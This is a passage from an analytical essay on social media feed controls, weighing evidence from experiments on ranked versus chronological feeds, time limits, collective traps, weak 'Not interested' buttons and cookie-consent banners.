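*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested prompting people to reflect on their preferences while they scrolled. In a ten-day study with 15 participants, the prompted group wanted to see 49.3% of the content in their feeds, compared with 20.3% for people who had to start each adjustment themselves. The system also adjusted the prompted group's feeds automatically by simulating the behaviour of someone with the user's stated preferences, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to this. People in the comparison group could start the same process by hand, but did so less than twice each on average,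 even though their feeds matched their wishes less well.

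## When people choose the engaging feed anyway

People in the *Compass* trial who got no prompts seldom adjusted their feeds, and few users choose ready-made alternatives to engagement ranking either. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that 76% of the active American users they recruited in 2023 were on X's ranked feed, the default, although a chronological feed was available in another tab. Reportedly, only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the non-profiled feed.

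Premise 4 holds that users, given the choice, will choose what they want and keep to it. A sceptic can reply that they already have, and that they want the engaging feed. This reply is harder to dismiss than an argument from clicks, because stopping to watch strangers argue may be an impulse, but staying with the same feed for years when another is a tap away looks more like a decision. Some people have also tried the alternative and gradually lost interest, as Mosseri says happened when Instagram tested a following-only feed. Advocates of control can't simply answer that these users are mistaken about what they want, because then no behaviour could count against premise 4.

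People might stay with an engaging feed for at least four reasons. More than one can apply to the same person, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| They prefer it | After weeks with a well-made alternative that is just as easy to reach, they go back, and they make the same choice when choosing a day ahead |
| They lack self-control in the moment | They accept limits on their own future use, or even pay for them, with no reward for doing so |
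| The alternative is hidden or worse made | Many more people use it once the company makes it prominent or improves it |
| They stay because everyone else does | They want money to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave together |

Someone who simply prefers the feed has no reason to pay for a limit on their future scrolling. Someone who stays only to keep up with friends has no reason to either, because her friends would still be on the platform if she limited her own use.

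### Assigned to a chronological feed

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to a reverse-chronological feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users became less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms. That could be because they preferred the ranked feed, or because the chronological feed was easier to stop using.

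Guess and colleagues report that the move to the chronological feed also increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. Some users may have left sooner because they were tired of politics. That would make the chronological feed a poor alternative, but it wouldn't show that they wanted the ranked one.

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could observe switches in both directions.

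| Feed before the experiment | Used X at least as much as before, if assigned the ranked feed | Used X at least as much as before, if assigned the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 82.1% | 76.8% |
| Ranked | 80.5% | 78.9% |

People used the platform more when they were given the ranked feed. Those who lost it hardly cut back, and the difference of 1.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A broader measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people gained the ranked feed and fell by 0.06 when they lost it, although the second change was not statistically significant. Most users of the default ranked feed therefore didn't seem to miss it much. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so losing the feed may have affected engagement as much as gaining it did.

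Two other results favour the sceptic. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, which suggests that the ranked feed was not doing people marked harm, at least over seven weeks. Some of the people who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves also seem to have picked the one that suited them. They were more likely to use X for hard news, by 73% to 68%, and news organizations supplied about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one.

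In both experiments, researchers assigned the feeds, and many people who received a chronological feed had not asked for it. This is very different from letting people choose their own ranking. Sorting by time ignores a user's tastes and requests such as "less politics". A person could dislike a chronological feed and still want a ranked feed that followed their instructions.

People may also choose the ranked feed because they like the alternative even less. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, though not the political ones. Piccardi and colleagues tested a less drastic alternative on X, keeping most of the platform's ranking but moving hostile political posts down. Participants with the altered feed opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 for the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from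 chance. They were also no more likely to drop out. This suggests that a feed can be made less hostile without driving people away, at least over ten days.

### Limits on one's own future use

The best evidence on self-control comes from time limits. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an Android app that recorded how long they used their phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used on their phones for a combined average of 153 minutes a day. The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people usually could not immediately override a limit they had reached.

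Although the researchers neither required nor paid participants to set a limit, 89% set one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit more than three weeks after the last survey. Access to the tool cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The effect faded only slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

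People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, and 58% would give up at least something. This is difficult to explain if they were already using the apps exactly as they wished. Participants without the tool also repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

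A separate part of the experiment tested habit. The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the offer ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than participants who had not been offered money, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Some of the time people spend in an app therefore results from how much they used it in previous weeks.

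Allcott and colleagues combine temptation and habit in a model. In simplified form, a person's use is:

minutes = (habit + taste − price + temptation) / d

Habit grows with past use, taste covers whatever else she enjoys about the apps, price is any money she gives up by using them, and d measures how quickly further minutes lose their appeal. When she plans tomorrow's use, temptation is zero, so she plans fewer minutes than she will spend. The extra minutes add to her habit, which raises her use on later days. In the experiment, the direct effect of temptation was estimated at 22 minutes a day. With the habit that builds up over time included, the model's estimate of the total effect is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

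According to the model, people would still choose to spend the other 69% of that time on these apps if they had no trouble with self-control, so the sceptic is right about most of their use. The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

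These estimates come from volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their own ideal use. The researchers expect simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. About 12 of the 22 minutes saved went to other apps on the same phone. Time limits also provide little evidence about ranking, because a person may enjoy every post in her feed and only wish she had stopped sooner.

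### A limit set in the morning and lifted at night

Economists call such a tool a commitment device, a constraint people place on their own later choices. People who expect to give in to temptation may pay to have the tempting option removed, but John notes in *When Commitment Fails* that they give up flexibility in return. A control set in advance can work this way because the person sets it when she isn't tempted, but it offers little protection if she can undo it as soon as she is tempted.

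Suppose that at breakfast the nurse sets a 30-minute limit on a video app, and she reaches it at eleven that night. Another half hour would give her 6 units of enjoyment but 10 units of tiredness the next day. Like Laibson's film viewer, she counts anything that comes later at half its value. At breakfast, both the enjoyment and the tiredness are still to come, so the extra half hour is worth ½ × (6 − 10) = −2, and she sets the limit. At eleven, the enjoyment is immediate, so the extra half hour is worth 6 − ½ × 10 = 1, and she lifts the limit.

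On another night, her sister posts videos of a new baby, and the extra half hour would give her 14 units of enjoyment. Even at breakfast, she would value it at ½ × (14 − 10) = 2, so she would have approved this exception in advance. The next table compares three designs for the limit, assuming that a delay is long enough for her to treat the enjoyment as coming later.

| Design of the limit | Ordinary night | Night of the baby videos |
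|---|---|---|
| She can lift it at once | 6 − 5 = 1, so she keeps scrolling | 14 − 5 = 9, so she watches |
| She can lift it after a delay | 3 − 5 = −2, so she goes to bed | 7 − 5 = 2, so she waits and watches |
| She cannot lift it | She goes to bed | She misses the videos |

The limit she can lift at once fails on the ordinary night, and the one she can't lift fails on the night she has a good reason to lift it. A delay works on both nights in this example, but only because we assume her temptation fades enough during the wait. If she were still just as tempted afterward, she would scroll on the ordinary night too.

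Participants in the limit experiment set limits that would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use across all apps, but their use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people "snoozing" their limits to give themselves extra time. The researchers had randomly assigned people to wait 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes before a snooze took effect, or to have limits they couldn't snooze. They left the comparison between these versions for a later paper, and in their 2026 brief they still treat the right amount of friction as an open question. They also note there that Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing let people override a limit immediately.

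Limits can even increase the time people spend. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes a series of experiments in which people who set their own limits for a short task, such as five minutes with Pinterest, generally spent longer on it. People may treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. Very low limits reduced the time spent. Because the task was so short, these results are weaker evidence about everyday use than a 12-week trial, but they are a reason not to assume that any limit is better than none.

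A commitment that works can also have drawbacks outside the setting it targets. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, tested an app that rewards university students for staying off their phones in class. Students who used it were more focused and attended class more often, but they spent less time studying outside class.

Most feed controls are as easy to undo as the limit that failed on the ordinary night. The nurse can ask at breakfast for less politics and delete the request at eleven. A platform could apply requests for less of something immediately but wait until the next day to reverse them. In Allcott's experiment, changes to a limit took effect the next day whether they loosened or tightened it. A topic setting has one advantage over a time limit, which interrupts the nurse just when she most wants to continue. If the setting works, she sees fewer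 arguments in the first place and may never think of lifting it.

### What low use of an alternative can prove

Suppose 6% of a platform's users choose an alternative feed. Perhaps only 6% want it and all of them have found it, or perhaps 60% would want it but only one in ten of them has found it. Either situation would produce the same 6%, so that figure alone doesn't show what the other 94% prefer.

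Low use of time limits can understate demand for them. About 5% of the people who took the first survey in the limit experiment already used an app to restrict their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. Only 23% of the rest said they were moderately or very interested in limits, yet 89% of those who received the tool, with guidance on using it, set limits that would have restricted them. Allcott and colleagues observe that most major platforms and devices already have such tools but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. Volunteers in a study of phone use are probably more interested in limits than most people, so a platform shouldn't expect 89% of its users to set them. Still, a company would have badly underestimated demand if it had relied on the original 5%.

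Some alternatives are also hard to keep. In June 2016, Twitter began a long-running experiment that withheld its ranking from a random 1% of accounts. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) note in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that users who received the ranking could switch it off only temporarily. Anyone who wanted a permanent chronological feed had to keep switching back to it, so the number of people using one on a given day would have understated how many wanted one.

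People may also not notice what an alternative feed does for them. For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers had users of X (formerly Twitter) spend a week on each of its two feeds. The news people saw changed quickly and substantially, but what they reported about the platform and their news stayed largely the same. A user who barely notices the difference between two feeds has little reason to look for the other one, so staying is only weak evidence that she prefers her current feed.

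Low use shows that an alternative, as the company currently offers it, leaves most people's feeds unchanged, so it fails as a remedy for most users, whatever they would have preferred. Low use would be good evidence of preference only if the platform made both feeds equally prominent, ranked both well, kept whichever setting a person chose, and waited until people had used each for a few weeks. The platform could then ask some users to choose a feed for now and others to choose one for next week. If both groups mostly picked the engaging feed, the sceptic would have a strong case. If the first group mostly picked it and the second did not, the result would look more like the one in Laibson's film example.

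### Staying because everyone else does

Even with perfect self-control and an excellent alternative, a person might keep using an app she wished did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how much each would need if all participating students at their university were also paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether students wanted all participants, themselves included, to deactivate, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that to happen.

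To give the answers real consequences, the researchers promised to carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. The table gives averages for students who used each app.

| Measure | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if other participants were paid to leave too | $40 | $36 |
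| Amount users would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users worse off because the app exists | 64% | 48% |

Answers to the first question put TikTok's worth to the average user at $59 a month. But in answer to the third question, the average user would pay to be rid of it if the others left too. When asked why they still used the apps, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out. Students without accounts would pay even more for everyone else to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

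These answers could have reflected a general dislike of technology companies or of seeing people on their phones. To check, the researchers asked students the same questions about map apps, which people can give up and still see their friends. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so the form of the questions probably didn't produce the negative results. Some students may have found the offer unrealistic. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of a joint deactivation at about 45% on average, but those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less. In the version published in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues again found a positive value by the standard measure and a negative value after counting the effects on people who don't use the apps.

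College students may be unusually sensitive to what their classmates are doing, so the amounts probably don't apply to older users. The pattern still differs greatly from a lack of self-control. A student who couldn't stop scrolling would benefit from a limit on her own phone, but a student who feared being left out would need the others to stop too. The two problems can also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out in their 2026 brief that one person's excessive use can draw in her friends, who may then form the habit themselves.

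The fear of being left out explains why people stay on a platform better than it explains why they keep its ranking. The nurse could ask Instagram for less politics and still see her friends' photographs. She might hesitate if her coworkers spent every lunch break discussing posts from the ranked feed, although Bursztyn and colleagues did not test that. If she wants the whole ward to use Instagram less, no setting on her own account can achieve that. Her coworkers would have to agree to cut back together. More than 145,000 American families have made a similar agreement, pledging not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same school grade have joined.

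## When a control changes little

The nurse's request for less politics could be sincere, precise and permanent and still have almost no effect, because the company's software determines how much weight the request gets. Premise 5 is that the system will follow such requests.

A control is cosmetic if it changes little of what people see, even if they like having it. To judge how much it changes, one has to compare the feed a person gets with the feed the same person would have got at the same time, after the same behaviour, without the control:

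effect of a request = 1 − (share of unwanted posts with the request ÷ share without it)

If politics would have filled 30% of the nurse's feed and her request cuts it to 27%, that is a 10% reduction, and she might never notice. No single figure separates a cosmetic control from a working one. Halving the number of baby photographs would be a poor result for a woman who has had a miscarriage, but someone bored with car reviews might be happy to see half as many.

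A control that works can look cosmetic in a platform's overall figures if few people use it. A working control can also be set badly. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, one participant rejected posts because of their language, but the system acted on the posts' subject instead. An unused control needs to be easier to find, and a badly set one needs a better way for users to specify what they want. To fix a cosmetic control, the company has to change how its system handles requests.

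### How much weight a request gets

Suppose a video app ranks its videos by this rule:

score = predicted seconds watched + λ × stated match

The stated match is +1 for something the user asked for and −1 for something she asked to avoid. λ (lambda) is the number of seconds of viewing that one point of match is worth. For the nurse, video A is a political argument with a predicted viewing time of 60 seconds and a match of −1. Video B is a cooking clip with a predicted viewing time of 30 seconds and a match of +1.

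| λ | A: political argument | B: cookery clip | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | Argument |
| 5 | 55 | 35 | Argument |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| 20 | 40 | 50 | Cookery clip |

The cookery clip wins only if 30 + λ is greater than 60 − λ, so λ must exceed 15. The platform sets λ, and the nurse can't see it. Her settings page would look the same whether λ was 5 or 20.

A λ of 5 would still reverse the order of any such pair whose predicted viewing times differ by less than 10 seconds. The nurse would see some dull political clips drop down her feed and might conclude that the control was working, while the arguments that hold her longest stayed at the top. A control can also become largely ineffective without anyone weakening it, because the threshold rises with the argument's predicted viewing time. If that time rose to 90 seconds, λ would have to exceed 30.

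On TikTok, pressing "Not interested" seems to have a considerable effect. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained an automated account to receive cooking videos, then copied its history to new accounts by replaying its viewing record to TikTok's servers. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not interested". The accounts that pressed the button watched each video first, so the click apparently outweighed the viewing. However, in five of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, skipping worked as well as the button.

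Studies of YouTube's buttons disagree. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or antireligious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic by a single method. For *Does This Button Work?*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the signal a click sent to YouTube depended on the volunteer's group, and in one group a click sent nothing.

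The table combines Mozilla's results, as Engadget reported them, with those of Liu and colleagues, who also surveyed American YouTube users.

| Control | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (automated accounts) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla's volunteers) | Users' rating of its effectiveness, out of 5 | Users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% | 3.4 | 56% |
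| Delete from watch history | 77% | 29% | 3.8 | 51% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% | 4.1 | 35% |
| "Dislike" | 45% | 12% | 2.5 | 94% |

The two studies found very different effects for "Not interested." Part of the gap may come from how they measured the effect, since Liu and colleagues counted videos on a topic, while Mozilla judged how closely new recommendations resembled the rejected ones. The automated accounts also kept rejecting the topic and never watched it again, whereas Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they normally would. Liu and colleagues point out that some volunteers may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected.

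Both results make sense if each click slightly lowers the system's estimate of a user's interest. Dozens of clicks would then work when no viewing contradicts them, but one click would do little for someone like the nurse, who keeps watching in a way that conflicts with her request. This explanation is untested, and the homepage figures are rough because they rest on five accounts per topic and method, with ten recommendations from each.

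### Requests that miss, fade or cost too much

Even a heavily weighted request can fail if it takes effect too late. If predicted engagement has already determined which posts are in the pool, the request can only reorder them. If a pool of 500 videos includes three about pottery, a request for pottery can move those three to the top but can't add a fourth. The sliders in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* have this limit because they re-rank a given set of posts, so turning up "caring" can't add a kind post that X left out.

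A request may also apply to only one part of a service. None of YouTube's buttons significantly reduced the unwanted topic among the suggestions beside a video, even when "Not interested" had almost cleared it from the homepage. Channels blocked with "Don't recommend channel" hardly ever came back, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16% to 24% of homepage recommendations.

Some requests expire on a known date, as on Threads, but others weaken over time or are overridden by new behaviour. In the last stage of the TikTok experiment, some accounts stopped rejecting a topic and began watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if an account then received significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". A renewed interest can be genuine, so a recommender shouldn't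 ignore it forever. But if scrolling through 200 videos can cancel a request, the request gives little protection to someone who made it to guard against her own habits.

Volunteers in Mozilla's survey described similar experiences. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% saw no change after using the controls, and 23% had mixed results, in which unwanted videos disappeared for a while and then returned. One participant got rid of medical videos but saw many of them again a month later.

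Topic controls can also work as designed and still miss what bothers the user. If the nurse mainly wants less shouting, an app could remove every political post and replace them with angry arguments about parking or dogs. "Fitness" covers both gentle stretching routines and videos that shame people's bodies or promote extreme diets. A user who wants only the stretching may have to accept the rest or give up the whole topic.

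Finally, a control can work but remove other features, as when pausing YouTube's watch history removes custom feeds. Engadget reports that some of Mozilla's participants tried to avoid unwanted suggestions by watching videos while logged out or connected to a VPN, which hides a user's location. Users who log out also lose access to their subscriptions and saved videos.

### Why a satisfied user proves little

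The easiest way for a company to evaluate a control is to ask people whether they like it. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether the controls worked or had random effects. When a control produced something unexpected, people often blamed themselves. Participants also answered questions about real social media feeds, where using the available controls made little difference to their satisfaction. Many relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly past posts they disliked.

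The random control raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but the true effect may be much smaller. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with 762 people, who browsed a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a slider that looked the same but shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. The largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Follow-up experiments, in which 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds, also found little difference.

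Vaccaro worked on the new study, which suggests a reason for the discrepancy. The original feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up new posts. People may have liked the variety, which would make part of the 2018 result a real benefit instead of an illusion. The newer feed kept loading posts as people scrolled, so they didn't need the slider to see more.

People who moved either slider did become slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think these users expected the slider to help and judged the feed accordingly. A button that swapped the first two threads barely affected satisfaction, so clicking alone doesn't seem to be enough. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) similarly found that having a choice does not generally create an illusion of control. A company therefore can't count on a fake control to please its users.

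Satisfaction is still a poor test of a control, however small the placebo effect is. A useful test must distinguish controls that work from controls that don't, and people were about equally satisfied with both sliders. Satisfaction can also underrate a working control, because users may not notice even large effects, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out. In *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), a study of TikTok designs, participants most liked a feed divided into pages, although its measured effects were subtler than those of another design.

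### What a platform gains from a weak control

Each time the cookery clip replaces the political argument, the platform loses 30 seconds of viewing, so ten swaps a day would reduce the nurse's viewing by five minutes. Any good publicity from launching the control would be the same whether λ was 5 or 20, unless someone measured the difference. A company that cares mainly about watch time therefore has a reason to promote the control and keep λ low.

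TikTok's internal documents about a time limit for teenagers, which became public in October 2024 through lawsuits by American states, suggest how a control can change little, although this one did not affect ranking. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), the tool prompted teenagers after 60 minutes by default, and in tests it cut their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok judged the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Boise State Public Radio (2024) quotes a project manager as saying, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

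Kentucky's lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Use fell by 1.4%. State lawyers chose these documents to support their case, and evidence from one project at one company can't show the motives behind every feed control. Still, the documents suggest that a control can be worth launching for its effect on journalists and lawmakers, even if it changes little for users.

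The New Inquiry argued that Facebook's feed controls gave the company more accurate information about users than it could infer from their behaviour. A platform therefore has a reason to collect users' requests even if they have little effect on what it recommends.

Defenders of the platforms can reply that a company planning for the long term would want its controls to work. Suppose a user without a control watches for 60 minutes a day and quits after 200 days, while a user with one watches for 50 minutes a day and stays for 300 days. The first watches 12,000 minutes in total and the second 15,000. The argument is stronger for subscription services, which depend on keeping customers.

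Stray and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta, Google and Spotify, cite work in which better controls increased engagement, but they observe that most users don't use controls. Companies have published little direct evidence on retention. Visits to Facebook eventually grew after Meta limited notifications, but Meta made that change, not users. The gains Meta reports from ranking by stated preferences were in relevance and sentiment, not in how long people stayed. If retention is the reason to offer controls, a company has no reason to offer one that helps people permanently reduce their use of the app.

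### How an outsider could test a control

A platform could answer many of these questions from its own records. Outsiders can learn a good deal without those records, most directly by creating matched accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did. They first checked that copied accounts received about as many cooking videos as the original. A tester would then apply the control to half the copies and run all the copies at the same time, because feeds change from hour to hour.

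TikTok's "Not interested" button removed about 70% of the cooking videos when measured against accounts that skipped them, and 84% when measured against accounts that kept watching. The first comparison is the fairest because someone who dislikes cooking videos would probably skip them anyway. A tester should also check every page where recommendations appear and label posts by tone as well as topic.

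The tester could also use matched accounts to estimate roughly how much weight a request gets. Some accounts could watch 20 videos on a topic and others 400, and the tester could then count how many clicks it takes to clear the topic from each feed. If the number rises steeply with past viewing, the control is least effective for people who have watched the topic most.

To test persistence, the tester would make a request and check the accounts after a day, a week and a month. Some copies of the account would keep rejecting the topic, some would scroll past everything at the same speed, and some would start watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues did not include the same-speed group in their relapse test, so their results can't show whether a request fades when nothing the user does contradicts it.

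Automated accounts don't get tired or change their minds, so researchers also need tests with people. Mozilla's group with the inactive button was a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of people who don't receive the change under test. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, explains how researchers can reorder people's real feeds and insert surveys into them. Researchers could use this method to give volunteers a control of known strength and compare it with the platform's own control.

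Only the platform can properly test the claim about retention. It would have to withhold a new control from a random group for several months, then compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. Comparing people who used the control with people who ignored it would be misleading, because people who adjust their feeds are probably more attached to the app already.

Testers should decide beforehand how large an effect would be worth having. Kaplan and colleagues warn that a change can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect. With enough accounts, a tester could reliably detect a fall in political videos from 30% of the nurse's feed to 29%, but she would still see almost as many of them as before.

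## Privacy consent as a precedent for shifting work to users

Even if the nurse has a control that works, she has to find it, set it, check the result, and repeat all this in every other app she uses. Premise 6 is that the result is worth the effort for ordinary users, not only enthusiasts. Experiments that last an hour or a few weeks are a poor guide to this, but privacy law offers decades of experience with a similar arrangement, in which people decide one company at a time what may happen to their data. Many of them click whichever option dismisses the prompt.

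### Where notice and choice came from

Under notice and choice, an approach to privacy law, organizations tell people about their data practices and people accept or refuse. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, uses the term privacy self-management for the wider idea that the law should give people rights and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits of sharing their data. He traces this idea to a 1973 government report on the growing use of computerized records. The report proposed that people should know which systems held records about them, and that nobody should use the records for a new purpose without their consent. Principles of this kind rarely specified which data an organization could collect or what it could do with them, so almost anything was permissible if people received notice and agreed.

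The approach reached the web in the late 1990s. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) cites a 1998 report that 92% of American commercial websites collected data but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of their practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, feared that new laws would hold back a young industry, so it encouraged companies to post privacy policies and took action against those that broke them. In theory, visitors would compare policies and choose the sites that protected them best, which would push the others to improve. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) quotes the agency's view that people could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

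In the United States, people often count as having consented if they keep using a service or fail to opt out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, instead requires a clear action, such as pressing a button. Solove considers this an improvement, but it means thousands of organizations have to ask for consent, and people give each request less thought as the requests become more frequent.

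### What critics think went wrong

Solove's main objection would hold even if everyone were rational and well informed. Too many companies collect data for anyone to manage their privacy with each one separately. People also can't judge the harm that sharing one piece of information could do, because the harm often comes from combining it with others. A pharmacy may record that a woman buys folic acid, and a map app may record her visits to a clinic. Neither fact reveals much, but a company that buys both records can guess that she is pregnant.

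Harm from feeds can also accumulate. One video about cutting out bread is harmless to most people, but two hundred diet videos in a month may not be. A "Not interested" button lets users respond only to the video on the screen.

In practice, people are not well informed either. In one survey that Solove cites, people correctly answered only 30% of questions about the privacy of their online transactions. Another source he cites found that only 0.5% of bank customers had opted out of data sharing. Simpler notices don't solve the problem, because a notice short enough to read leaves out much of what people need to know. Lists of topics have the same weakness. Instagram's list is easy to read partly because it omits the predictions and weights that determine which running video a person sees under "Running".

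Critics also object that the arrangement moves responsibility from the company to the individual. When American lawmakers held hearings on recommendation algorithms in 2021, companies including Facebook and Twitter proposed "transparency and user control". Sara Collins of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replied that this would repeat the mistake of notice and choice. She compares harmful ranking to a product design defect, which the manufacturer has to fix. Some of her examples are harms that no feed setting can fix, such as discrimination in who sees job and housing advertisements.

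Collins objects to lawmakers accepting user controls in place of stricter rules, not to companies offering more of them, and this is where the precedent is most worrying. A company criticized for its ranking can point to the "less politics" button, much as a data broker can point to a privacy policy, and reply that the nurse could have changed her settings. But lawmakers can still regulate a company that offers the button. Solove, too, considers self-management a necessary part of privacy law, but thinks the law relies on it too heavily. In 2024 he proposed that clicking to agree should permit only limited uses of data, and that companies should still owe people duties of loyalty and of avoiding unreasonable risk.

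### The hours nobody spends reading

McDonald and Cranor asked how long it would take to do what notice and choice expects. They measured the privacy policies of 75 popular websites and found that a typical one had about 2,500 words, or ten minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. They then estimated how many different websites an American visited in a year:

hours per year = minutes per policy × websites per year ÷ 60 = 10 × 1,462 ÷ 60 ≈ 244

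Their lower and upper estimates are 181 and 304 hours a year. The central figure works out at 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming each policy for the answer to one simple question would still take 154 hours a year. The article's conclusion gives 201 hours for reading, which doesn't match its own calculation. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* cites a much larger estimate of 76 working days, or 608 hours at eight hours a day.

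The number of websites is the weakest part of the calculation. McDonald and Cranor had only monthly figures, so they multiplied by twelve and then reduced the total to allow for repeat visits. They based that reduction on how often people returned to the same sites from week to week within a month. Over a whole year, repeat visits could make up a larger share, which would lower the estimate. But the calculation also leaves out the time needed to compare rival sites, and McDonald and Cranor think including it might roughly double the estimate.

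They also estimated the national cost of reading privacy policies at $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion of online advertising in 2007. That figure depends heavily on valuing an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it, so the estimate in hours is more reliable. Hardly anyone spends this time, because hardly anyone reads the policies, but the estimate shows that the consent system depends on work people were never going to do.

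### How the banner shapes the answer

Cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept small files that can let companies track them from site to site, take much less time. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One version listed categories such as analytics and marketing, each with a box that was already ticked for some visitors and empty for others. They compared their results with about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. The table covers visitors who accepted or declined everything.

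| Boxes when the banner appeared | Accepted everything, German website | Accepted everything, Cookiebot's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Already ticked | 83.55% | 98.84% |
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |

On the German website, 0.16% was about two people out of 1,239. Visitors' attitudes to tracking can't have differed that much between the two groups, so most were probably submitting the banner as they found it. They typically took seven or eight seconds. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked a banner, 44 said one reason was that it annoyed them, and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy.

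*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect with subtler changes. The researchers used a browser extension to show consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States as they browsed normally. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants consented to a specific selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. The researchers then showed participants a chart of their answers. Five agreed or strongly agreed that these matched their ideal, and 11 disagreed at least somewhat. Most participants were young and had degrees, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so other people might have found the pop-ups harder to use.

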